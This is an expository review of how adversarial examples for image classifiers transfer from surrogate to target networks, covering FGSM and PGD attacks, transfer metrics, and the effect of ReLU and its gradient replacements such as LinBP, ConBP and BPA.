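# Transfer of adversarial examples between neural networks: activation functions, architecture and the choice of surrogate

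## How adversarial examples transfer and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label. Raising some pixel values and lowering others, by amounts too small for a person to notice, can change the label. The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, ε. Researchers working on images usually apply it to each pixel, so that no pixel value may change by more than ε. A common limit is 16 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255.

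Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network also fools a second network with different weights, architecture or training data, even though the attacker had no access to the second network's internals. The attacker computes the example on one network, called the surrogate, and then tries it on another, called the target. Success rates range from less than 10% to nearly 90%, and researchers disagree about why. One possible cause is the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. ReLU, a very common choice, has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. It is an open question whether this makes ReLU networks poor surrogates for targets with smoother activations.

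Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples and their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They trained small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and distorted test images until one network got all of them wrong. A second network, trained on the same half of the data as the first, misclassified 26.2% of these images, and a third, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of about the same size gave error rates of 2.6% and 2.4%. When they enlarged the distortions by about 40% on average, the two transfer rates rose to 98% and 43%. All three networks used the sigmoid, a smooth activation, so transfer is not limited to ReLU networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of networks and introduced the one-step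 attack that most later work builds on. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind to misclassify 84.24% of their examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reached 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google, after only 800 queries. These hosted systems are a decade old, and the MetaMind classifier only recognised digits.

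### The attacker without access

In the white-box setting, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how its error responds to each pixel. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, distinguishes between the kinds of attack that are still possible. Some query the target many times and use its output scores, or only its labels, to guide the search. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on a surrogate model without querying the target, then submits it to the target.

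The surrogate can be any network that does the same task as the target. An attacker who trains one on their own data "relies somewhat on luck", as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) puts it, whereas one who trains it to mimic the target can raise the success rate with more effort. In the MetaMind attack, which used mimicry, Papernot and colleagues began with 150 digit images, or in a second version with 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. They asked the target to label the images and trained a surrogate on the answers. Then they moved each image a small step in the direction in which the surrogate's output changed fastest, added the new images to the old ones, asked for labels again and retrained. After six such rounds, the two surrogates classified digits with accuracies of only 81.20% and 67.00%, but 84.24% and 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on them fooled the target.

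Most experiments on transfer use ordinary, separately trained networks as surrogates instead of training surrogates to imitate the target. This makes the comparison cleaner, because the surrogate's training uses no information from the target.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. For an image x with true label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for an x′ within the budget such that f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label y\*, so the condition becomes f(x′) = y\*. (The "target" in "targeted" is a label. The target model is something else, and the literature lives with the clash.)

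Untargeted adversarial examples, which need only cause an error, transfer much more easily than targeted ones, which must produce a chosen label. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested both kinds on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples made on one of the networks, ResNet-152, fooled the other four on 81% to 89% of the images. The changes to the images were fairly large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. Targeted examples made on a single network also caused errors on the others, but almost never produced the chosen label. A large share did so only when they were made by attacking several surrogates at once. Transfer figures below refer to untargeted success unless stated otherwise.

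### Computing the example

All the standard attacks start from the loss J(x, y), the number that training drives down and that grows as the model's answer for x moves away from the true label y. Its gradient with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓJ(x, y), lists for every pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a small change η the loss is roughly

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·η.

The attacker wants g·η as large as possible while no entry of η exceeds ε in size. Each pixel contributes gᵢηᵢ, and the best choice is to move it by the full ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. The total gain is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

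x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation and is exact for a purely linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to drive such a classifier to 99.9% error on MNIST with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They also explained why tiny changes suffice. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the signed step changes the output by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by at most ε.

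A deep network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at x goes stale as the image moves away from x. The iterative method, I-FGSM, therefore takes T small steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient at each one:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

Here Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Wang and colleagues use T = 10 and ε = 16/255, which they describe as common practice.

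Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the same update. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the formula in the form above and describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences. PGD differs in that it starts from a uniformly random point inside the budget, which *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) writes as x₀ = x + U(−ε, +ε). The same paper also lists projection in place of clipping as a difference, but the two operations are identical under a per-pixel budget. The random start guards against a bad starting position on the loss surface. Madry and colleagues, who introduced PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), ran it from 100,000 random points around single images and found no restarts that ended at a significantly different loss.

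A targeted attack replaces y with the desired label y\* and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the image moves towards that label.

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate but can make it weaker on the target. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and another convolutional network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. On a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, the success rates were 11.9% for FGSM and 7.5% for I-FGSM. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) suggests, without testing the idea, that iterated attacks overfit to the surrogate's particular weights. A popular remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum, which reduces abrupt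 changes of direction. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images and VGG-16 on 57.9%.

### A signed step worked by hand

Take an "image" of three pixels. At this image the surrogate's input gradient is (3, −1, 0.2) and the target's is (2, 1, −0.5). The attacker knows only the surrogate's gradient, so the FGSM step is ε·(1, −1, 1). To first order, this step changes the target's loss by

ε·(1·2 + (−1)·1 + 1·(−0.5)) = 0.5ε.

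With access to the target, the attacker would have stepped by ε·(1, 1, −1) and raised the loss by ε·(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε. The transferred step raises the target's loss by only a seventh as much. As long as the linear approximation holds, the attacker would need an ε about seven times as large to get the same rise by transfer.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a direction works on a model if it has a positive dot product with that model's gradient and ε is large enough. The surrogate therefore does not need the right sign for every pixel. In the example it has the wrong sign for two of the three, but the step still succeeds because the target is most sensitive to the third. If all entries of the target's gradient had equal size and the surrogate got a share p of the signs right, the transferred step would achieve 2p − 1 of the full gain, which is nothing at p = 0.5 and a tenth at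 p = 0.55. A tenth can be enough for the attack to succeed, because the full gain is a sum over many entries (150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels).

The usual measure of how far the two gradients agree is gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between them. Here it is 4.9/(3.17 × 2.29), or about 0.67, which is much higher than one seventh. The two figures differ because the sign function enlarges the surrogate's small third component (0.2) to the same size as its large first component (3), and the third has the wrong sign for the target. A step in proportion to the surrogate's gradient, scaled to the same per-pixel limit, would be ε·(1, −1/3, 1/15) and would raise the target's loss by about 1.63ε. Liu and colleagues found something similar on real networks: at about the same root-mean-square size, one-step examples made with the plain gradient transferred better than those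 made with its sign. This three-pixel example proves nothing about ImageNet, but it shows that a signed step can transfer poorly even when the cosine is high.

### Two ways to count success

Suppose an experimenter runs a one-step attack on 100 images that the surrogate and the target both classify correctly. The attack fools the surrogate on 60 of them. Of those 60 examples, 36 also fool the target, as do 6 of the other 40. The transfer rate counts only examples that fooled the surrogate, so it is 36/60, or 60%. The attack success rate on the target counts every image tested, so it is 42/100, or 42%.

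If an iterated attack fools the surrogate on all 100 images and the target on 45 of them, its transfer rate and attack success rate are both 45%. The one-step attack has a higher transfer rate (60%) but a lower attack success rate (42%).

Something close to this happens in practice. Kurakin and colleagues published both measures for the same pairs of networks. The figures below are for two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training examples. The tests used 1,000 images and ε = 16. The least-likely-class attack is iterated and targets the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, though any wrong label counts as a success in the table.

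| Attack | Error rate on the surrogate | Transfer rate | Attack success rate on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| I-FGSM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

FGSM's transfer rate is ten points higher than I-FGSM's, but its attack success rate is one point higher, which is noise on 1,000 images.

In the last row, the transfer rate is 13% and the attack success rate is 32% because Kurakin and colleagues exclude images that the surrogate already misclassified from the first measure but not the second. The two would otherwise agree, since practically every example fools the surrogate. The surrogate, Inception v3, gets about 22% of unmodified ImageNet images wrong. Thirteen per cent of the remaining 78% is about 10 points, so some 22 of the 32 points must come from images that the surrogate misclassified before the attack. Liu and colleagues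 avoided the problem by using only images that all their networks classified correctly. The choice of images is one of several ways in which a test protocol can inflate a result.

The transfer rate measures how often an attacker succeeds when they test every example on the surrogate and submit only those that fool it, while the attack success rate measures how often they succeed when they submit every example. The transfer rate can mislead when used to compare surrogates, because its denominator is the number of examples that fool the surrogate, which differs from one surrogate to another. If a surrogate is hard to fool, only a few examples are counted, and these may be unusually strong, so it can look like a better surrogate than it is.

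Papers use inconsistent names for transfer measures, so two papers that both report "60% transfer" may have measured different things. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) define "fooling rate" in their list of terms as the share of images that the target misclassifies, and a page later as the share of examples successful on the surrogate that also fool the target. In the MetaMind paper, "success rate" means success on the surrogate and "transferability" means the target's error rate. Liu and colleagues report the target's remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

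### The activation functions

An activation function a(z) takes the weighted sum z that reaches a unit and returns the unit's output. It matters to an attacker mainly through its derivative. For a small network with one hidden layer, f(x) = v·a(Wx), the input gradient is

∇ₓf = Wᵀ(a′(Wx) ⊙ v),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each unit's contribution to the gradient thus passes through the slope of its activation. Where the slope is zero, the contribution vanishes.

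In the table, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic sigmoid, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

| Function | a(z) | a′(z) | Slope at −1 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0; 1 for z > 0 | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| ELU (α = 1) | z for z > 0; eᶻ − 1 for z ≤ 0 | 1 for z > 0; eᶻ for z ≤ 0 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
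| Softplus | log(1 + eᶻ) | σ(z) | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| SiLU | z·σ(z) | σ(z) + z·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)) | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | Φ(z) + z·φ(z) | −0.08 | 0.5 | 1.08 |

ELU multiplies its negative branch by a parameter α, so its slope just left of zero is α. Its slope on the right is 1, so the slope jumps at zero unless α = 1. Even with α = 1, the slope has a corner at zero, where it stops rising and stays at 1. The slopes of Softplus, SiLU and GELU have no corners.

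ReLU differs from the other four activation functions in two ways. Its slope jumps at zero, and its slope is exactly zero for every negative input. Replacing ReLU with softplus removes both features, so an experiment that makes only this swap cannot show which one mattered. Leaky ReLU separates them because it gives negative inputs a small constant slope, such as 0.01, but keeps the jump.

### Smoothness of the activation, the model and the loss

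The word "smooth" is common in this literature and can refer to the activation function, the whole model or the loss around a finished adversarial example.

An activation function is smooth if its slope changes without jumps. Of the five functions in the table, only ReLU is not smooth. One can check whether a function is smooth from its formula, before training.

Model smoothness concerns the trained network: how slowly its input gradient changes as the input moves. A standard way to express it is the smallest number β for which

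‖∇ₓJ(x + δ, y) − ∇ₓJ(x, y)‖ ≤ β‖δ‖

holds for all inputs x and all moves δ. A small β means that the gradient at one point is still a good guide some distance away, and this quantity appears alongside gradient alignment in theoretical bounds on transfer. Read strictly, the definition gives a ReLU network no finite β at all, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. A fair comparison has to look at moves of a realistic size, and then the weights matter as much as the activation. Take two functions of a single input. The slope of softplus(40x) climbs from 0.7 to 39.3 as x goes from −0.1 to 0.1. The slope of ReLU(0.1x) jumps over the same stretch, but only from 0 to 0.1. The function with the smooth activation has by far the less stable gradient.

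A related quantity is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on this constant for the layers of an early ImageNet network and found values between 2.75 and 11. These bounds limit the size of the gradient but not how abruptly the gradient changes, so they do not measure model smoothness in the sense above.

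Flatness is a property of an adversarial example x′ and the surrogate on which the attacker computed it. An example is flat if the surrogate's loss hardly changes within some distance ρ of x′. The intuition is that a target resembles a slightly shifted surrogate, so an example that still fools the surrogate after small shifts is more likely to fool the target. Flatness and model smoothness can each occur without the other. If the loss is a linear function, J = w·x, its gradient never changes, so the model is as smooth as possible, yet the loss can change steeply around every point. A ReLU network is not smooth, but where all the units of one layer are off, small changes to the input don't change the loss.

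An attacker can also search for flat regions of the loss without modifying the surrogate. RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation) first finds the small shift that lowers the surrogate's loss the most, then computes its next step from there. This favours examples whose loss stays high under small shifts. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of images, against 36.5% for I-FGSM. RAP also uses many more gradient computations per step, so flatness may not explain all of the improvement.

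## The view that ReLU spoils the surrogate's gradient

The attacker has only the surrogate's input gradient to work from, and inactive ReLU units contribute nothing to it. Some researchers blame this loss for the weak transfer of standard attacks, and others blame the jump in ReLU's slope at zero. Both groups can cite the finding that replacing ReLU's slope with another function when computing the gradient, while leaving the surrogate's weights and outputs unchanged, can roughly double the attack success rate on other networks.

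### Backpropagation through ReLU

For a network with L hidden layers, the input gradient of an output f is a product of matrices:

∇ₓf = W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ ⋯ W_LᵀD_L v.

W₁ to W_L are the weights of the layers, and v is the weights of the output. Each D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the slopes of one layer's units. With ReLU, each entry is either 0 or 1.

A route from a pixel to the output passes through one unit in each layer, and a single inactive unit blocks the gradient along it. This loss of signal is called gradient truncation. If half the units in each layer were active, independently of one another, a route through 15 layers would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of staying open. Real units are not independent, and there are so many routes that plenty stay open. But which ones do depends on the exact weights and image, so a second network will have a different set of open routes.

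The truncated gradient is still correct for a very small change to the input, but attackers make larger changes and then try the result on a different network.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three hidden units have pre-activations of −0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, and one pixel feeds all three with weight 1. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the units' outputs are −3, 1 and 1. The gradient for the pixel is then −3a′(−0.1) + a′(0.2) + a′(1.5), where a′ is the slope of the activation function. The table lists this gradient for ReLU and for four other slopes. Two of those are from softplus with a sharpness parameter β, whose slope is σ(βz) and which approaches ReLU as β grows.

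| Slope used | At −0.1 | At 0.2 | At 1.5 | Gradient for the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 1.07 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.525 | 0.679 | −0.26 |
| SiLU | 0.450 | 0.599 | 1.041 | 0.29 |
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 |

Now suppose the target is the same small ReLU network, except that its first unit has a pre-activation of 0.1 instead of −0.1. That unit is active in the target, so the target's gradient is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. An attacker following the ReLU surrogate's gradient would brighten the pixel, which is wrong for this target. The constant slope and softplus at β = 0.5 give the right sign. If the target's first unit were at −0.1, as in the surrogate, ReLU would give the right sign and the other two would give the wrong one. An attacker who changes the slope is therefore assuming that a unit just below its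 threshold in the surrogate may well be above it in the target.

The softplus slope σ(βz) is exactly the probability that the pre-activation z is positive after adding random noise from a logistic distribution with scale 1/β. It therefore equals the average ReLU slope over many copies of the unit with randomly shifted pre-activations. The shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.18 at β = 10 and about 3.6 at β = 0.5, so at the lower value, whether a unit is on in the surrogate has little effect on its slope. This argument for replacing ReLU's slope applies equally when the target is a ReLU network.

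### Three replacements for the slope

The first of these methods came from a test of Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks are nearly linear. If so, a more linear surrogate should produce examples that transfer better. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Guo, Li and Chen deleted every ReLU from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Using I-FGSM with ε = 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, they found that success against a wide ResNet rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, even though the deletion had reduced the surrogate's accuracy. Retraining the altered network raised the success rate to a peak of 91.4%, after which further training lowered it. FGSM examples from the altered network transferred worse than those from the original until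 the altered network had been retrained.

Guo and colleagues then used linear backpropagation (LinBP), which keeps the ReLUs when computing the outputs and drops them only when computing the gradient. In the formula above, it replaces the matrices D with the identity from a chosen layer onward. It needs no retraining and reached 91.6% against the same wide ResNet. *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021) extends the idea to the gradients that train a network's weights.

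One of the CIFAR-10 results for LinBP is probably the best evidence that ReLU's gradient is misleading. FGSM fooled the VGG-19 surrogate itself on 66.7% of images with the true gradient and on 92.5% with LinBP's. For a very small step, no direction increases the loss more than the sign of the true gradient, so at ε = 0.03 the true gradient must be a poor guide to how the loss changes, even on the network it came from.

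LinBP needs a correction in networks with skip connections. Each block in a residual network such as ResNet-50 adds its input to its output, z′ = z + F(z). The block's derivative is 1 + F′(z), where the 1 comes from the skip connection and F′ from the layers it bypasses (the residual branch). Setting the ReLU slopes in the branch to 1 makes F′ larger, so the branch outweighs the skip connection in the gradient. Guo and colleagues therefore multiply the linearised F′ by a factor α that restores its original size, which they call renormalisation.

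On ImageNet, they changed the last eight blocks of a ResNet-50 surrogate and attacked five other networks. They used 5,000 images that all the targets classified correctly and up to 300 steps per image. At ε = 0.05, average success rose from 38.6% to 75.5%. Targeted success stayed low, rising from 0.2% to 6.7% with PGD and ε = 16/255.

In *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues doubted that linearity explained LinBP's success. A constant slope also has no jump, and they conjectured that this continuity helped instead. Their method, ConBP, uses ReLU for the outputs but computes the gradient with the slope of softplus (β = 0.5), which is continuous but not constant. They reasoned that if ConBP did as well as LinBP, linearity could not be the cause.

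They first tried it on VGG19, which has no skip connections, so renormalisation does not apply. With the slopes unchanged, I-FGSM fooled the six targets on 37.7% of images on average. The next table shows the results as they changed the slopes in more layers, starting from the output end.

| Layers changed | LinBP, surrogate fooled | LinBP, average on targets | ConBP, average on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
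| 1 | 100% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 46.7% | 41.6% |
| 7 | 93% | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| 9 | 92% | 23.7% | 46.3% |
| 15 | 66% | 17.5% | 54.6% |

ConBP fooled the surrogate on every image, however many layers were changed. LinBP's examples transferred better when few layers were changed, but as more were changed, its transfer rate fell sharply while ConBP's kept rising. On ResNet-50 with renormalisation at ε = 0.05, LinBP reached a transfer rate of 73.4% and ConBP 82.4%, against a baseline of 38.2%.

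These figures need some caution because Zhang and colleagues never give the number of test images. Almost all their rates are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 images. (The exception is a row for a different attack, whose figures match those of Guo and colleagues to the second decimal.) With 100 images, a single rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. At ε = 0.03, their ResNet-50 baseline is 32.0%, whereas Guo and colleagues measured 22.2% with the same surrogate architecture and the same five target architectures. LinBP's drop from 46.7% to 17.5% is too large to be noise, but the nine-point difference between 73.4% and 82.4% is less certain.

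The third replacement is the backward propagation attack (BPA). In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) attribute the problem to truncation of the gradient, which occurs in max-pooling layers as well as in ReLU. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the others get a slope of zero. BPA replaces ReLU's slope with that of SiLU. In max-pooling, it uses a softmax to spread the gradient over the whole window, giving larger values larger shares.

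The experiments used 5,000 images, ε = 8/255 and ten steps. Three of the nine target models had undergone a form of adversarial training. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD's average success rate was 17.6% with ordinary gradients, 29.3% with LinBP and 37.1% with BPA. With VGG-19, the averages were 14.1%, 15.0% and 29.3%.

BPA's lead over LinBP on ResNet-50 comes mostly from its change to max pooling. With only the ReLU slopes changed, BPA averaged 31.0%, less than two points above LinBP. The remaining six points came from the change to ResNet-50's single max-pooling layer, which is separate from the activation function. VGG-19 has five such layers, and Wang, Tong and He do not separate the effects of the two changes on that network.

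BPA also adds less to attacks that are already strong. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby points. BPA raised it from 41.2% to 53.5%, a gain of 12 points against 19 or 20 for plain PGD. LinBP's gain fell from 12 points to 4. Averaging over nearby images and softening the slopes probably fix some of the same problem. (The BPA figures for three further attacks, DIM, TIM and DA, are identical to the last digit on all nine targets. At least some of these are presumably copying errors.)

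### Linearity, continuity or truncation

Zhang and colleagues' VGG19 results count against both linearity and continuity. The most linear gradient transferred worst. LinBP's slope is 1 everywhere and therefore continuous, yet when LinBP changed nine or more layers, transfer was worse than with the unmodified gradient. Their table therefore contradicts their conclusion that a continuous slope is sufficient for better transfer.

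A continuous slope doesn't seem to be necessary either. In one experiment, Wang, Tong and He randomly replaced zeros among ReLU's slopes with ones. At a replacement probability of 0.5, an active unit has a slope of 1 and an inactive unit has a slope of 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is neither continuous nor linear, yet average success with MI-FGSM rose from 26.7% to 32.4%, about the same as the 32.3% from replacing every zero. The experiment supports the truncation account, as Wang, Tong and He say, but it is also the best evidence against the need for continuity, which they do not discuss.

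Truncation has difficulties of its own. LinBP removes all the truncation by ReLU in the layers it changes, so on this account it should not collapse when it changes more of them. Deleting gradient signal on purpose also does less harm than one would expect. Wang, Tong and He set random entries of the gradient to zero at one point in ResNet-50. Deleting half of them lowered average success from 26.7% to 25.2%, and deleting nine tenths lowered it to 20.1%. The direction is what they predicted, but an attack that can lose half its signal at that point for a point and a half is hardly starved of gradient. (Pruning a network is a different operation, because it changes the outputs too.)

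They offer one more piece of evidence, a measure they call relevance. It is the rise in the surrogate's loss after a step along the computed gradient, divided by the step size:

(J(x + ε∇J) − J(x))/ε.

Over 1,000 images, the measure averaged 149 with ordinary gradients and 241 with BPA's. But it does not correct for the gradient's length. Doubling the length doubles the move and so roughly doubles the rise, and filling in zeros may well lengthen the gradient. Signed steps ignore length, so the higher average is weak evidence that BPA's gradients have a better direction.

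Softplus at β = 0.5 and SiLU, the two slopes that did best, both pass some signal through units just below their threshold while giving more weight to units that are clearly active. LinBP has only the first property, and ReLU has only a crude form of the second. This would explain why LinBP works when applied to a few layers but fails when applied to many, since each added layer loses more of the information about which units are on. A leaky slope, such as 0.3 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, would have both properties and keep the jump at zero. Comparing it with softplus would isolate the effect of the jump. The coin-toss experiment comes closest to this comparison, and the jump did no visible harm in it.

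*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) explains the gains of LinBP and eleven other methods without reference to the shape of the slope. It attributes them to weaker interactions between pixels, so that the effect of changing one pixel depends less on the changes to the others. It includes a proof that LinBP's perturbations have smaller interactions than those of an ordinary multi-step attack. The proof concerns a simplified LinBP that takes infinitely many tiny steps and drops the sign and clipping operations. The proof also needs a workaround because LinBP's outputs and gradient belong to two different functions, so the usual matrix of second derivatives does not exist for it.

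The number of steps matters too. If ReLU's gradient simply pointed the wrong way, a better gradient should greatly help even a one-step attack. It did on CIFAR-10, where LinBP raised FGSM's average success from 55.1% to 69.8% with VGG-19 as the surrogate and ε = 0.05. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM's success rose only from 36.1% to 39.5%, while I-FGSM, run for 300 steps, gained 37 points on the same targets. This suggests that LinBP helps more by limiting the overfitting that Kurakin and colleagues suspected in iterated attacks than by correcting bad gradient directions.

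LinBP's gains also vary a lot between laboratories. With PGD, a VGG-19 surrogate, CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, Guo and colleagues report a rise in average success from 61.0% to 84.1% over five targets. Wang, Tong and He tested the same surrogate architecture, data and budget against the same five kinds of target and found a rise from 52.4% to 54.1%. The networks were trained separately, and Guo and colleagues ran up to ten times as many steps. Whatever the cause, the gain is not a fixed property of ReLU, since it fell from 23 points to 2 when another group repeated the test.

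### Skip connections without a change to the activation

On ResNet-50, much of LinBP's gain depends on renormalisation. Zhang and colleagues measured LinBP and ConBP with and without it. The table gives average success over five targets.

| ε | Baseline | LinBP, no renormalisation | LinBP, renormalised | ConBP, no renormalisation | ConBP, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 32.0% | 31.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% | 66.4% |
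| 0.05 | 38.2% | 45.8% | 73.4% | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.2% | 72.8% | 93.4% | 91.6% | 96.8% |

At ε = 0.05, LinBP gains 35 points in all. Changing the slopes adds fewer than 8 of them, and renormalisation adds the other 27 or so. At ε = 0.03, LinBP without renormalisation does no better than the baseline. Renormalisation has no effect unless the slopes are changed, because the factor α equals 1 with ReLU's true slopes. But the size of the gain it adds shows that the balance between skip connection and residual branch matters at least as much as the slopes inside the branch.

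ConBP appears to need renormalisation much less, since it reaches 75.2% without it. Scaling may be part of the reason. The slope of softplus at β = 0.5 lies between 0.38 and 0.62 for pre-activations from −1 to 1, so in that range ConBP resembles LinBP with every slope cut to about a half. A constant factor has no effect in VGG19, because the attack uses only the sign of the final gradient, but in ResNet-50 it shrinks the residual branch relative to the skip connection. The gap without renormalisation, 45.8% for LinBP against 75.2% for ConBP, therefore reflects both the shape of the slope and its size. With renormalisation the gap is 9 points, which is a fairer estimate of the shape's effect.

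In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed the Skip Gradient Method. This attack leaves every ReLU slope unchanged and multiplies the derivative of each residual branch by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1, so a block's derivative becomes 1 + γF′(z). The factors multiply during backpropagation to the image, so routes through many residual branches lose the most weight.

The idea came from a small experiment with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG19 as the target. When the gradient bypassed the last two residual branches entirely, the attack's success rate rose from 52.5% to 62.1%. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) starts from a similar experiment and extends the method to other forms of skip connection.

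In the full tests, Wu and colleagues used 5,000 images, ten steps and ε = 16/255. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the success rate against Inception v3 rose from 26.6% with PGD to 57.2% with the Skip Gradient Method at γ = 0.2. With DenseNet-201, which has about thirty times as many skip connections, it rose from 36.0% to 65.5% at γ = 0.5. ResNet-18, which has few skip connections, gained only about 6 points at γ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to low-level information that skip connections carry and that different networks use in similar ways.

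The Skip Gradient Method improves transfer by removing still more signal from the residual branch, whereas BPA and LinBP restore signal that ReLU removed. The truncation account could still explain part of this improvement, because the skip connection bypasses the ReLUs in the branch and so the method also reduces their influence. But the branch also contains convolutions and normalisation layers, which might be what makes its gradient specific to the surrogate.

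Changing the slopes seems to add something beyond rebalancing. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the Skip Gradient Method averaged 52.1% with its best decay factor, LinBP averaged 75.5%, and the two together averaged 78.9%. The small gain over LinBP alone suggests that the two methods' effects overlap.

### The targets are ReLU networks too

The claim under test is that a ReLU surrogate is poorly suited to targets with smooth activations. The gains from LinBP, ConBP and BPA would support this claim only if they were larger on smooth targets than on ReLU targets, or at least appeared on smooth ones.

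On ImageNet, Guo, Zhang and their colleagues attacked Inception v3, DenseNet, MobileNet v2, PNASNet and SENet, plus a ResNet when the surrogate was VGG19 or Inception v3. Wang, Tong and He added Inception-ResNet v2 and the adversarially trained Inception models. In their standard published forms, all of these networks use ReLU as their main activation, rather than GELU, SiLU or softplus, although MobileNet v2 caps its ReLU at 6 and SENet adds sigmoid gates that rescale its channels. The CIFAR-10 targets are also ReLU networks.

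So the gains come from attacks by ReLU networks on other ReLU networks. Surrogate and target have the same activation in these experiments, so a mismatch between activations can't be the problem that the new slopes fix. At most, the results show that the ordinary gradient of a ReLU network is a poor basis for transfer in general. They don't show that a network trained with a smooth activation would be a better surrogate, because ConBP and BPA take the weights of a network trained with ReLU and soften its slopes afterwards, whereas training with softplus or SiLU would produce different weights. BPA in its present form can't be tried on surrogates that lack ReLU and max-pooling. Wang, Tong and He give transformers as an example and leave them to future work.

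The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes attacks on targets with smooth activations. It puts methods that alter the surrogate's forward or backward pass in a separate category, model-related attacks. MI-FGSM, which alters neither, fooled the transformers ViT, PiT and Swin, which use GELU, on 14.5%, 22.5% and 28.1% of images when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. It fooled VGG-16, a ReLU network, on 57.9%. Mismatched activations could explain the gap, but so could other differences, since transformers differ from ResNet-50 in nearly everything else too.

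Better attacks on the same surrogate close most of the gap. MEF, which samples gradients around the current image and searches for flat regions of the loss, reached 68.4% on ViT, 80.8% on PiT and 88.3% on Swin. OPS, which combines transformations of the image with random perturbations, reached 90.6%, 95.3% and 96.3% on the same three models. Neither method replaces ReLU's slope. If ReLU limits what an attacker can learn from a surrogate about a GELU target, the attacker can largely overcome that limit by computing more gradients.

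## The view that model smoothness and gradient alignment decide transfer

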